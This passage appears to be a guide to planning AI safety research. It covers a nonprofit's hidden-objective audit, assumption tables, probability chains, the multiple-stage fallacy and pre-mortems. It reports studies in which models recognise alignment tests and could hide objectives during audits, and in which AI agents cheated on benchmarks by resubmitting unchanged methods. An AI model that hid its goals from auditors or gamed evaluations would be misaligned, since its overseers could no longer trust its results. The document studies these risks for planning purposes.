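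| Developers keep releasing their newest models | Yes | Moderate: one has paused | Two developers keep their best models internal for six months | None | Prepare a version for use before internal deployment |
| Frontier models stay near the level of human experts until the end of 2028 | Yes | High: progress is fast | Models reliably finish week-long software tasks before July 2027 | None | Finish a basic version by the end of 2027 |
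| Designing an audit still takes human researchers | Yes | Moderate | AI agents build a tool that beats the team's on AuditBench | Try such agents, to hasten the failure | Train staff for adoption work |
| A developer can retrain a model that fails the audit | Yes | Low: developers already adjust training after tests | None needed | None needed | None needed |
| A leading conference accepts the paper | No | High | None needed | None needed | None needed |

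The last two rows show why an assumption must pass both tests to deserve attention. Conferences often reject papers, but the team could post its paper online and carry on. The whole plan depends on the retraining assumption, but that assumption is unlikely to fail.

*Measuring alignment eval tells* (Girit, Hariharan and Shor, 2026) presents evidence against the assumption that models won't recognize the audit. The researchers had AI agents explore 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests, and found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looks fake or a task looks like a trap. The nonprofit's audit is an alignment test, so a model that recognizes it could hide an objective more carefully during the audit than in ordinary use.

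A shaping action usually protects an assumption, but Dewar and colleagues also allow for actions that make an assumption fail when planners would prefer that. The nonprofit wants users to be safe, whoever designs the audit. If AI agents can do the design work faster, the team should want its assumption about human researchers to fail, even if that disrupts its work plan.

The team can't do everything in the table at once. To decide whether an action can wait, Dewar and colleagues ask how soon the assumption could fail, how well anybody could see the failure coming, and how long the action takes. An action can wait if a warning will come early enough, or if there will be no warning but the action is quick enough to take afterwards. The nonprofit would certainly notice the lack of a signed agreement in June 2027 and could switch to open models in a few weeks, so that hedge can wait. A method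 for examining internal activity might take six months to build, and the first clear sign of trouble could come when a developer's staff are already running the audit, so the team should start on the method now.

Hedges sometimes undermine shaping actions. Backing away from a wild animal gives you a head start but may provoke the attack. Similarly, the nonprofit weakens its case for access if it tells a developer that open models would do nearly as well.

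### The assumptions behind adjusting current models

The most popular approach to alignment, adjusting existing models through training or by steering what happens inside them, rests on a longer list of assumptions. The 2025 Shallow Review, a survey of the field compiled by Arb Research, calls this approach "iterative alignment" and estimates that more than 500 people at AI companies work on it. The review's theory of change for this work consists almost entirely of assumptions, which the table below puts in plainer words.

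| Assumption | About | Can researchers test it now? |
|---|---|---|
| Language models do not seem very dangerous | AI systems | Yes, for current models |
| No mesa-optimisers: training does not produce a model that pursues goals of its own | AI systems | Partly, with planted objectives |
| A model cannot deceive people well on its first attempt | AI systems | Partly, if it does not recognize the test |
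| Models learn concepts much like human ones | AI systems | Partly, by examining their internal activity |
| Models do not simulate characters with aims of their own | AI systems | Hardly |
| Models can learn what people want despite errors in the training data | AI systems | Yes, by adding known errors |
| Alignment is a superficial feature, so small adjustments are enough | AI systems | Yes, for current models |
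| Training for wanted behaviour also removes unwanted behaviour | AI systems | Yes, by testing on failures left out of training |
| Perhaps, people can partly see a model's thoughts | AI systems | Yes |
| Language models might scale to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most tasks | The world | Only as it happens |
| Progress is generally smooth | The world | Partly, from past trends |
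| The relevant capabilities are harder to achieve than alignment | The world | Partly, by comparing rates of progress |
| *Not on the list:* developers look for failures and fix them before release | Developers | Yes, from their records |

The list includes no assumptions about developers, but adjusting a model helps only if its developer looks for the fault and delays the launch long enough to fix it. The word "we" in the original makes this omission easy to miss, because "tuning for what we want" assumes that the people doing the tuning want what everyone else wants. The list also omits assumptions about governments, and an assumption about political will has already proved wrong elsewhere in the field.

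The Shallow Review repeats the same list word for word in two other 2025 entries, *Inoculation prompting*, on prompting mild misbehaviour in training so that it doesn't spread, and *Inference-time*, on steering. These techniques are quite different, and each must also depend on conditions of its own. The review's entry on monitoring a model's written reasoning is more useful to a planner because it includes the condition that matters for that method. The reasoning has to reflect what the model is really doing, and training must not teach the model to obscure it.

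The plan depends most on the table's assumptions about early deception and smooth progress, which researchers can only partly test. Iterative alignment is a loop in which people observe a fault, adjust the model and look again. If a model can deceive them competently the first time it tries, they won't see a fault to correct. If capabilities jump, what they learned from the last model may not apply to the next. By contrast, if errors in the training data turned out to matter, developers could pay for better data and keep the approach.

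Some of the other assumptions have been tested directly. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten failures, including flattery, deception and leaking private information. The agents worked on small open models and optimized several benchmarks for each failure. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. When the agents optimized only one benchmark, the result didn't generalize. Training for wanted behaviour therefore seems to carry over, provided it covers a fault in several forms.

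In another experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of a more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. About 2,400 examples raised that version's alignment score to 65 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for the released model after Anthropic's full training. This supports the view that alignment is superficial, at least for the ten failures. But the early version had already had some alignment training, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether such gains persist after heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks. The Shallow Review describes evidence that small adjustments can also do a lot of harm, since training a model on one narrow antisocial task can make it misbehave broadly.

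Researchers can also measure how much of a model's thinking they can see. The *February 2026 progress report* (2026) from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, describes experiments on how much a monitor benefits from reading an agent's reasoning. If that benefit shrank from one generation of models to the next, it would be a clear signpost that the assumption was failing.

AI progress can be smooth relative to the computing power and research effort behind it but abrupt in calendar time. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), assumes that capabilities will not jump if computing power and research effort grow steadily. It separately assumes that AI could speed up research and so accelerate progress. Both assumptions can be true at once. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures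 of capability and compared how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. This doesn't contradict DeepMind's assumption about smooth progress, but it matters to a team with a two-year grant, which has to plan in calendar time.

An early signpost for whether language models will scale to AGI is harder to find. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), entirely new designs are likely to appear once researchers reach the limits of the current one, and such designs are inherently hard to predict. A run of disappointing models would be a late warning.

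Whether alignment is the easier problem remains open. In its essay on bumpers, Anthropic makes the narrower claim that existing techniques can align early AGI systems, at least under ideal circumstances. It also expects that nobody will soon be able to reliably predict whether a particular attempt will work. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capability because feedback on capability is easier to get. Their agents could test a method after about 30 minutes of training, but harder alignment failures may appear only in work that lasts days.

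### Assumptions about timing

The nonprofit's plan assumes that frontier models will stay near the level of human experts until the end of 2028, but the record of recent forecasts gives it reason to doubt this. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, as what they expected in six months usually took between six and 18 months.

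Todd, who expected faster AI progress than most, estimated that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026. It reached 94 per cent by September of that year, a level he had expected only around 2030. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026.

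Todd gives two explanations for his errors that other planners can use. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often put his forecasts halfway between the faster trend and the older one. The faster trend continued, and those forecasts were too slow. He also mistook small early gains in benchmark scores for slow progress, although on the curve that scores usually follow, a rise from 2 to 4 per cent is as large a step as one from 10 to 20. His errors come from 18 months of unusually fast progress, so they can't show that forecasts will always be too slow. Most forecasters, including Todd, were right that AI would not yet have had large effects on employment or economic output.

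A forecast that comes true early is a signpost for the nonprofit. The team should write down now what it expects models to do by particular dates, because it will be easy to say afterwards that the progress was no surprise. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd names METR's time horizon as the one benchmark he would watch. It measures how long a task a model can complete with a given reliability, in the time the task would take a human. Most forecasters expected the horizon at 80 per cent reliability to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it reached that length in April. If models pass the week-long mark in the nonprofit's table before July 2027, the team should stop improving the audit and finish a version that developers can use.

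Chen and colleagues' study is a signpost for the assumption that audits still need human designers. They asked 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each on an idea for fixing one of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the humans tackled, after 6.4 hours on average. The agents cost about $4 an hour each and the humans $150. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference. The comparison favours the agents somewhat, since the humans could not revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

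These agents worked on failures that a benchmark can score. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that much of alignment research can't be scored this way. They expect automated research on hard-to-supervise tasks to contain systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice, leaving developers confident in a model that isn't aligned.

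Benchmarks can score only part of the nonprofit's work. AuditBench measures how well a method finds planted behaviours, so agents may soon be better than the team at designing the search. No benchmark can yet test whether planted objectives resemble the ones that arise by themselves, or whether an executive will believe the result. The team could therefore hand the search to agents and spend its own time on those questions. It should keep some test models out of the agents' reach, because Chen and colleagues found agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in case it scored higher by chance.

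Fast progress could also break several assumptions at once. The nonprofit has six assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable, so there are 63 possible combinations of failures (2⁶ − 1). Dewar and colleagues advise planners to treat each assumption separately unless a particular combination clearly matters. The combination caused by fast progress does matter, because more capable models would be better at recognizing the audit and at designing a replacement for it, and developers might also decide to keep such models internal. If that happened, a basic audit at the end of 2027 would be more useful than a polished one a year later.

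## Estimating the chain and finding its weakest link

Labels such as "high" and "moderate" are enough for picking out the assumptions worth watching. They are not enough for working out how likely the whole plan is to succeed, or which link the nonprofit should improve first. For that the team has to give each link a probability and multiply:

P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

P is the chance that all n links hold, and each p is the chance that one link holds given that every earlier link has held. So the probability for adoption is the chance that a developer adopts this audit given that the method already works on frontier models, not the chance that developers adopt audits in general.

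Suppose, for illustration, that the team settles on probabilities of 0.5 for working on research models, 0.4 for carrying over to frontier models, 0.3 for adoption, 0.5 for action on findings and 0.5 for averting harm. Their product is 0.015, about one chance in 67, although no single link looks hopeless. Adoption is the weakest link, meaning the step least likely to succeed if all the steps before it have succeeded.

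### Where effort pays

If meetings with a developer's testing staff raised the chance of adoption from 0.3 to 0.4, the total would rise to 0.020. Raising the link from prototype to research models by the same amount, from 0.5 to 0.6, would bring the total only to 0.018. Because the links are multiplied together, the total rises by the same proportion as the link that improves, and 0.1 is a third of 0.3 but only a fifth of 0.5.

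Reliability engineers use the same reasoning to decide which part of a machine to improve. Birnbaum's importance measure, proposed in 1969, is the rate at which a system's reliability, P, changes as one component's reliability, pᵢ, changes and the others stay fixed. In the lecture slides *Component Importance*, Rausand writes it as the partial derivative ∂P/∂pᵢ. For components in series, which must all work, this equals P/pᵢ, so the least reliable component has the highest importance. In *TPK4120*, the notes for a reliability course, Vatn (2021) connects this result to the saying that a chain is no stronger than its weakest link.

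| Link | Chance | Importance (P/pᵢ) | Total after ten more points | Total if the link were certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Works on research models | 0.5 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| 2. Carries over to frontier models | 0.4 | 0.038 | 0.019 | 0.038 |
| 3. Adoption | 0.3 | 0.050 | 0.020 | 0.050 |
| 4. Action on findings | 0.5 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| 5. Harm averted | 0.5 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |

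The importance of a link in a chain is also the chance that all the other links hold, so the third and fifth columns match. Adoption decides the outcome only in the 5 per cent of cases where every other link holds.

Birnbaum's measure leaves out how much work each improvement takes. Raising adoption by ten points adds 0.005 to the chain's overall probability of success, while raising the research-model link by ten points adds 0.003. Adoption is therefore the better target only if its ten points take less than five-thirds as much work. If the research-model improvement would take three months of laboratory work, the limit for adoption is five months. Six researchers who know how to improve a method but have never sat in on a release decision might need longer than that.

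### A second route to adoption

A regulator might require the audit even if no developer wants it. If the chance of this is 0.1, independent of whether a developer adopts the audit voluntarily, the chance that at least one route works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.9) = 0.37. Adding 0.3 and 0.1 would double-count the cases where both happen. With 0.37 in place of 0.3, the total rises from 0.015 to 0.0185.

The extra route also changes where effort helps most. Rausand shows that when either of two components is enough, the more reliable one has the higher importance, because improving a backup helps only when the main component fails. Ten more points on voluntary adoption would now bring the total to 0.0230, against 0.0220 for ten points on the regulator. Ten points on carrying over to frontier models would bring it to 0.0231, very slightly the best of the three, even though adoption by both routes together,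 at 0.37, is still the weakest link. A difference of 0.0001 is too small to decide between projects, but the weakest link isn't always the best target, even when every point takes the same effort to gain.

This assumes that the routes are independent and that a developer acts on findings equally often in both cases, and either assumption could be wrong. A scandal over a hidden objective could prompt developers and regulators to act at the same time. A company that runs the audit only because the law requires it may look for reasons to dismiss the result.

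### Links that succeed or fail together

Suppose the team arrived at 0.5 for action on findings by asking how often developers in general would delay a release over a worrying test. That is the wrong question, because the developers who adopt the audit are not typical. Imagine that the nonprofit is equally likely to be dealing with a cautious developer or a careless one:

| Developer | Adopts the audit | Acts on a finding | Does both |
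|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| Careless | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Average | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.21 |

Multiplying the two averages gives 0.15, but the true chance of both is 0.21, so the whole chain comes to 0.021 instead of 0.015. The formula is correct, but the team should have entered the chance of action given adoption, which is 0.7. This differs from the average chance of action because adoption is evidence that the developer is cautious, since five in six adopters are.

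Errors of this kind can be very large. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* describes a paediatrician who estimated the chance of two crib deaths in one family, the Clarks, by squaring the chance of one, 1 in 8,500, to get 1 in 73 million. But there is evidence that crib deaths run in families, perhaps because of shared genes or surroundings, so a second death is more likely after a first.

If the nonprofit's five values were only averages of this kind and the team knew nothing about how the links depend on one another, the chance of all five links holding could be anywhere from 0 to 0.3. It would be 0.3 if the other four links held whenever adoption did.

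Dependence can also lower the total. Cautious developers probably have the best tests already, so the companies most willing to adopt the audit may be the ones that need it least. Rausand warns that Birnbaum's measure, in the form of a simple derivative, doesn't work for dependent components either. The team should settle the conditional probabilities before it ranks the links.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

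Some people reject this sort of multiplication entirely. In 2016 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for arguments that break an event into stages, assign each a probability, and multiply them into a small number. His main example was an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages, from an early "free-for-all" to an "endgame", and gave Trump about a 50 per cent chance of passing each (0.5⁶ is just under 0.016). By March 2016 Trump had passed four of them. Silver's numbers implied a 25 per cent chance of passing the last two, while prediction markets put that chance at about 74 per cent.

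Yudkowsky identified three errors in such arguments:

- **People fail to condition.** Silver was probably picturing the later stages with the Trump of 2015 in mind, and not a candidate who had already won several contests. Even people who know they should condition on earlier successes tend to adjust too little when the success is only imagined.
- **They forget other routes.** An outcome may not need every stage on the list.
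- **They prefer middling probabilities.** Each extra stage then pulls the answer toward zero, and a motivated sceptic can always think of more stages. The market price implied something like 90 per cent for one of Trump's last two stages and 80 per cent for the other, which would have sounded overconfident from a pundit.

Yudkowsky concluded that people shouldn't reason this way at all. One forecast is weak evidence for that conclusion, since events with a 2 per cent chance do sometimes happen. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, accepts that Silver may have been right to give Trump a low chance in advance. According to the entry, Silver's more likely mistake was giving Trump only a 50 per cent chance at each of the last two stages, even assuming he had passed the first four.

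Yudkowsky's other example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman on cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope that someone can revive them later. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that all his estimates were conditional on the earlier steps, that he knew of no other route with a comparable chance, and that he had wanted cryonics to work. He conceded that conditioning on surprising successes is hard, and that his first attempt had so many categories of "other" problems that they added up to a 75 per cent chance of failure. But he defended the method on the grounds that businesses routinely estimate what share of people will get through each step toward a purchase, and he thinks the resulting figure is much better than a guess at the overall rate. A commenter who had made predictions for the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research programme, remembered its best forecasters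 multiplying stages all the time.

These replies show that the method can work, though they rely on recollection. The business example doesn't transfer very well because a shop can correct its numbers by watching thousands of customers pass each step, while the nonprofit has only one audit and two years.

Conditioning is the hardest part to get right. Another commenter noted that, on Kaufman's own numbers, there was only about a 3 per cent chance that freezing somebody and keeping them frozen would go well. If it did go well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become a large and successful industry, and that would make revival more likely too. Similarly, before estimating whether a developer will act on findings, the nonprofit's team should write down how the first three links might have succeeded. If a company adopted the audit because it had recently caught a real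 hidden objective and its executives were frightened, then 0.5 is too low an estimate of the chance that it will act.

The team can also check a middling probability by splitting that step into smaller ones and estimating each. Adoption, for example, might become four steps, from a tester hearing of the audit to somebody finding computing time and an engineer for it. If the team gives each step 0.5, the chance of adoption falls from 0.3 to 0.06 and that of the whole chain from 0.015 to 0.003, although nobody has learned anything new. The four steps would have to average about 0.74 to produce the original 0.3. If the two estimates of adoption differ, the team has to decide which it believes.

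Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, took similar precautions. To estimate the chance of a catastrophe by 2070, he assigned a conditional probability to each premise of a long argument, and his overall figure was more than 10 per cent. He worried that the result might depend too much on the number of premises, because people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability. So he restated the argument with fewer premises, and again in terms of things going well. He also pointed out that an argument with very few premises can hide how many separate things have to be true.

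### Plausible stories and missing links

People who don't multiply at all tend to make the opposite error. The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. In July 1982 the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The geometric mean of their answers was 0.14 per cent. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. Their mean was 0.47 per cent, more than three times as high, even though the two events together can't be more likely than the suspension alone.

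The invasion supplied a cause, and Tversky and Kahneman thought people found it more natural to judge how likely the effect was given that cause than how likely both were together, and then anchored on the higher figure. A theory of change is unusually likely to produce this mistake because it consists of causes and effects. Each mechanism the nonprofit adds makes its story more convincing, even though success becomes less likely with each condition that has to hold. Tversky and Kahneman still considered scenarios useful for stimulating the imagination and showing that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using them as the main way of estimating probabilities.

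People also overestimate the probability of long chains when no story is involved. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel in which people could bet on drawing a red marble once from a bag that was half red, or seven times in a row from a bag that was 90 per cent red, replacing the marble after each draw. Most chose the seven draws, although the chance of winning was 0.48, compared with 0.50 for the single draw. They seem to have started from the 90 per cent and not adjusted far enough downward.

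Links missing from the map cause a related problem. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system could fail into branches. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) found that people were quite insensitive to what had been left out of one. People also judged a branch more important when it was shown as two separate branches. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) reported that when branches are removed, people don't move all of the missing probability to the branch for "all other" causes. A vague "something else goes wrong" at the end of the nonprofit's map would therefore probably get too low a probability.

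The nonprofit's own map has a gap like this. If the team chose 0.5 for action on findings by imagining an audit that had just found something, then no link covers whether any new model has a harmful hidden objective to find. If the chance of such a model appearing in time were 0.2, the total would fall from 0.015 to 0.003. The team could add the link, but it can't affect whether such a model appears, so it keeps 0.015 and describes it as the chance of success if one does.

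Some of these errors make a chain look too unlikely and others make it look too likely, and they don't reliably cancel. A team that is pleased with its plan should probably worry more about missing links, while a sceptic who has listed fifteen stages should worry more about failing to condition each stage's probability on the success of the earlier ones.

### Products, minimums and sums

Multiplying makes a claim about how the parts of the work fit together. The economist Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, explored this claim in a model that he named after the seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. Production takes n tasks, and each worker's skill, q, is the share of the product's full value that survives that worker's part. Leaving out machinery and other capital, expected output is

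y = n × B × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where B is output per worker when everybody performs perfectly. A bad enough mistake in any one task ruins the product, and a firm cannot make up for quality with quantity. Two mediocre chefs do not add up to a good one.

Small differences compound, so five tasks at 0.9 keep 59 per cent of the value, while five at 0.8 keep only 33 per cent. Improving a task is also worth more when the others are done well, which is why firms in Kremer's model that already have skilled workers bid the most for another. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, quotes the economist David Autor applying the idea to automation: when machines make some steps more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable. If AI agents raised the nonprofit's research-model link from 0.5 to 0.9, raising adoption by ten percentage points would add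 0.009 to the overall estimate instead of 0.005. Better automated research would therefore give the team a reason to spend more time with developers.

The order of the links doesn't affect their product, but it does affect how much work a failure wastes. In a version of the model where tasks happen in sequence, the most skilled workers do the last ones, because a mistake there wastes everything done before. Kremer's example is Rembrandt, who had assistants prepare the canvas and paint most of a figure, then painted the face and hands himself. A research team can sometimes avoid this waste by testing a late link early, which is another reason for the nonprofit to visit a developer's testing staff before the design is final.

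Backups are different because a better first option makes the second less valuable. Kremer mentions two pilots, one of whom takes over if the other fails. Voluntary adoption and the regulator are related in the same way in the nonprofit's plan.

A minimum fits better than a product when the links are capacities rather than probabilities. Suppose the nonprofit can prepare the audit for 20 models a year, a developer's staff can run it on six, and the people who approve releases can study four reports. Then four models get a full review, and faster work by the nonprofit adds nothing, whereas in a product improving any link helps at least a little. Jones uses weak links of this general kind in *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* to help explain why some countries are so much poorer than others, since a problem at any point in a production chain can reduce output.

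Adding contributions makes sense when they can replace one another. If five groups each find different faults in a model, the developer can fix them all, and one group's failure doesn't undo the others' work. Multiplying the groups' chances of success would make the field look much less promising than it is.

Economists have a standard formula that covers the whole range. In the version for two equally important tasks in *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025), a worker with skills a and b produces

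Y = (½(a^ρ + b^ρ))^(1/ρ)

where ρ depends on how easily one task can make up for the other. Take skills of 0.9 and 0.3. If ρ is 1, the tasks substitute perfectly and output is their average, 0.6. As ρ approaches 0, output approaches the square root of their product, about 0.52. As ρ falls without limit, output approaches the smaller skill, 0.3. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effect on the economy, has the same feature on a much larger scale: the harder it is to substitute one task for another, the more the tasks that AI cannot yet do hold back the rest.

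Real plans mix these forms. The estimates for the nonprofit's five links multiply, its two routes to adoption back each other up, and the reviewers' time may limit what the whole plan can achieve. For each pair of boxes, it helps to ask what would happen if one went badly. If the other would then be useless, it makes sense to multiply their estimates.

### Using the estimates

Rausand recommends starting with rough numbers, calculating each component's importance, and then spending most of the time getting better data on the most important ones. For the nonprofit, this means learning more about adoption before refining its guess about research models. If each estimate could be off by 0.1 in either direction, adoption is between 0.2 and 0.4 and carrying over to frontier models is between 0.3 and 0.5. The team can't be sure which of the two is weaker, but it can be fairly confident that one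 of them is the weakest link.

The estimates also expose disagreement, provided that people write them down separately before they talk. Suppose one researcher gives the five values above, and a colleague gives 0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4. Their estimates of the plan's overall chances are nearly the same, at 0.015 and 0.014. But the colleague thinks developers would be glad to have the audit and that it almost certainly won't work on their models. The first researcher would therefore spend the next six months talking to companies, while the colleague would spend them getting access to a larger model. They need to discuss how far results from small models carry over, and they can look for evidence on that.

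We can conclude much less from the total itself. With the same ten-point errors, it could be anything from 0.004 to 0.043. That range is too wide to compare this project with a rival whose total is 0.02, especially if the rival's map has three links and stops at adoption. Funders who commission forecasts for grants face the same problem. A low total isn't a reason to reject a project either, because a 1.5 per cent chance of preventing a very large harm may be worth six salaries.

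The 0.015 estimate covers only one sequence of events with one end result, so it is not the chance that the project does any good. Carlsmith calls his estimates lower bounds, since a catastrophe could happen without all of his premises being true. The audit could likewise protect users by a route missing from the diagram. The chain also leaves out the expertise the project might build and the false confidence it might give a developer.

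## Running a pre-mortem on a research plan

The estimate also leaves out problems that nobody on the team has thought of, or that somebody has thought of but kept quiet about. In a pre-mortem, the team looks for these problems by imagining that its plan has already failed and writing down why.

### Klein's procedure

The exercise comes from Gary Klein, a psychologist who studies how people make decisions. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, describes five steps:

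1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the project has failed spectacularly.
3. For a few minutes everybody works alone, writing down every reason they can think of for the failure, especially the ones they would normally consider impolitic.
4. Each person in turn reads out one reason, starting with the project manager, until the group has recorded them all.
5. After the session, the project manager goes through the list looking for ways to strengthen the plan.

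In two of Klein's examples, somebody in the room already knew about the problem. In the first, a team was about to supply algorithms to military planners. A member who had been silent throughout a long kickoff meeting pointed out that one algorithm would take hours to run on some of the laptops in the field. The developers had already built a much faster shortcut but had been reluctant to mention it. In the second, at another organization, an executive said that a research project had "failed" because there was too little time to prepare a business case before a company review. Nobody had mentioned time constraints in the 90-minute kickoff meeting.

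EFCOG's *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* (2017), written by contractors at US nuclear sites, gives the most detailed instructions. The facilitator describes an imagined failure so bad that team members avoid each other's eyes in the street. The team then writes down reasons for the failure in silence for up to 20 minutes, because in ordinary brainstorming the most vocal people dominate and the rest follow them or start trying to solve the first problem raised. Team members take turns reading out one reason at a time, so that the first speaker doesn't cover everything on the others' lists. EFCOG also suggests inviting a "wild card", an experienced person from outside the project, and holding the session early, when criticism of the plan is less likely to sound like criticism of a colleague.

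Announcing the failure as a fact should help for a similar reason. If a leader asks what might go wrong, people can reply that probably nothing will, and anyone who disagrees looks disloyal. If the leader says the project has already failed, people only have to discuss why. In a guide to correcting biased judgments, Soll, Milkman and Payne (2016) write that people who look back on a failure, even an imaginary one, tend to find causes they miss when they look ahead. They add that the method needs more research.

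The exercise also changes what earns respect in a meeting. McDermott (2023), who worked for Klein as a new graduate, remembers feeling pressure to say something insightful to show that she belonged. That is better than pressure to keep quiet, though it may lead people to prefer a clever reason for failure to a likely one.

### The 30 per cent claim

According to Collins, in *The premortem*, a 1989 study by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington found that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened gave about 30 per cent more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons. A team that would otherwise have listed ten reasons might list 13, but the extra three could all be useless. Klein misreports the study in his article when he writes that imagining an event has already occurred makes people 30 per cent better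 at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes.

Klein's version has spread anyway, and other writers have changed it further. *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow* describes the result as a 30 per cent gain in the accuracy of identifying future outcomes. The Alliance for Decision Education presents the figure as a probability instead of a gain, telling readers that they have a 30 per cent chance of correctly identifying future outcomes if they imagine that an event has already occurred.

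### What later tests found

Most of the evidence on pre-mortems is about people's confidence in a plan. In 2010 Veinott, Klein and Wiggins gave 178 university students a plan for dealing with an outbreak of H1N1 flu. Each student did a pre-mortem, listed pros and cons, listed only cons, gave a general critique, or was in a control group. According to Collins, the pre-mortem reduced confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. When the students then suggested solutions, confidence also recovered most in the pre-mortem group.

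Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop in confidence among 53 students who evaluated a university's response to a security breach. Students who imagined that the plan had failed lost more confidence than those who imagined it had succeeded or did an unrelated task. In a second experiment, with 43 students, doing the pre-mortem alone or in a group made no detectable difference to confidence.

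A pre-mortem may lower people's confidence in a plan without improving their judgment. The psychologist Hirt describes many experiments in which people who explained how a hypothetical outcome might happen then considered it more likely, so a pre-mortem could make people doubt a good plan as well as a bad one. The nonprofit has already put its chances at 1.5 per cent, so it needs to find reasons for failure it hasn't thought of more than it needs to be less confident.

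The best evidence on the reasons themselves comes from *How to Catch a Black Swan*, Gallop's experiment with 101 experienced programme managers and engineers. They worked in teams of four to six on a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo, and had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes. About half used a pre-mortem and the rest brainstormed. A panel of senior academics scored the results without knowing which method each team had used. The pre-mortem teams found more risks that were both creative and plausible, and proposed better changes. They were also better at identifying the surprises that had disrupted the real project behind the exercise. With teams of that size, though, the comparison involves only about twenty teams.

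An earlier experiment had a similar result. Dickinson (2018), in *Team Performance and Reducing Risk*, reports that Trotman, Simnett and Khalifa tested the two methods on 111 auditors from a large accounting firm who were looking for fraud risks. The auditors identified more risks, and better ones, with the pre-mortem.

Nuclear contractors ran 39 pre-mortems at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina over almost eight years and identified 1,232 risks, an average of 32 per session. Of the 425 risks that later went into formal project registers, 74 per cent came from a pre-mortem. That share is high partly because the pre-mortem came first and so picked up the obvious risks. The pre-mortems missed the other 26 per cent, which were found in later reviews.

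Teams seem to be worse at acting on what they find. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) studied ten teams on year-long projects. The teams listed an average of 17.8 reasons for failure, and one of the main reasons was that the game was too complex, but few teams simplified their game. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies of 2,345 people who were predicting sports results, setting health goals or solving anagrams. Pre-mortems lowered their confidence but did not affect whether they acted to improve their results. They also led people to blame causes outside their control, such as luck or the weather, more than their own skill or effort. These people were working alone on their own predictions and goals, and a team with a shared plan may behave differently. Dickinson describes a study of 187 undergraduates in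 which teams did act after a pre-mortem. Still, the nonprofit would be wise to agree on at least one change to its plan, and who is responsible for it, before the meeting ends.

### A pre-mortem on the audit

The nonprofit holds its session in January 2027, with an engineer from another organization as the wild card. The director says it is now December 2028 and the project has failed badly. This prompt will mostly produce stories in which the audit doesn't work or nobody uses it, so after the first round the director changes the scenario. In the new one, the audit worked, a developer adopted it, and users are worse off than if the nonprofit had never existed.

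| Round | What somebody wrote | Why the five links don't show it | Change to the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The two people who understood the code left to join a developer | The map shows steps, not who can carry them out | A second person learns to run each part |
| 1 | We told our funder that a developer would give us access, and I never believed it | The team had listed access as an assumption, but nobody had admitted how much they doubted it | Ask for access in February and tell the funder about the fallback |
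| 1 | We spent the autumn polishing the paper while the developer's staff waited for code they could run | Both tasks help the plan, and the map doesn't show that they compete for the same weeks | Finish usable code before the paper |
| 2 | The audit found nothing, so the developer cut back its monitoring of a model with an objective the audit cannot detect | The chain follows only models that fail the audit | State what the audit misses on the first page of every report |
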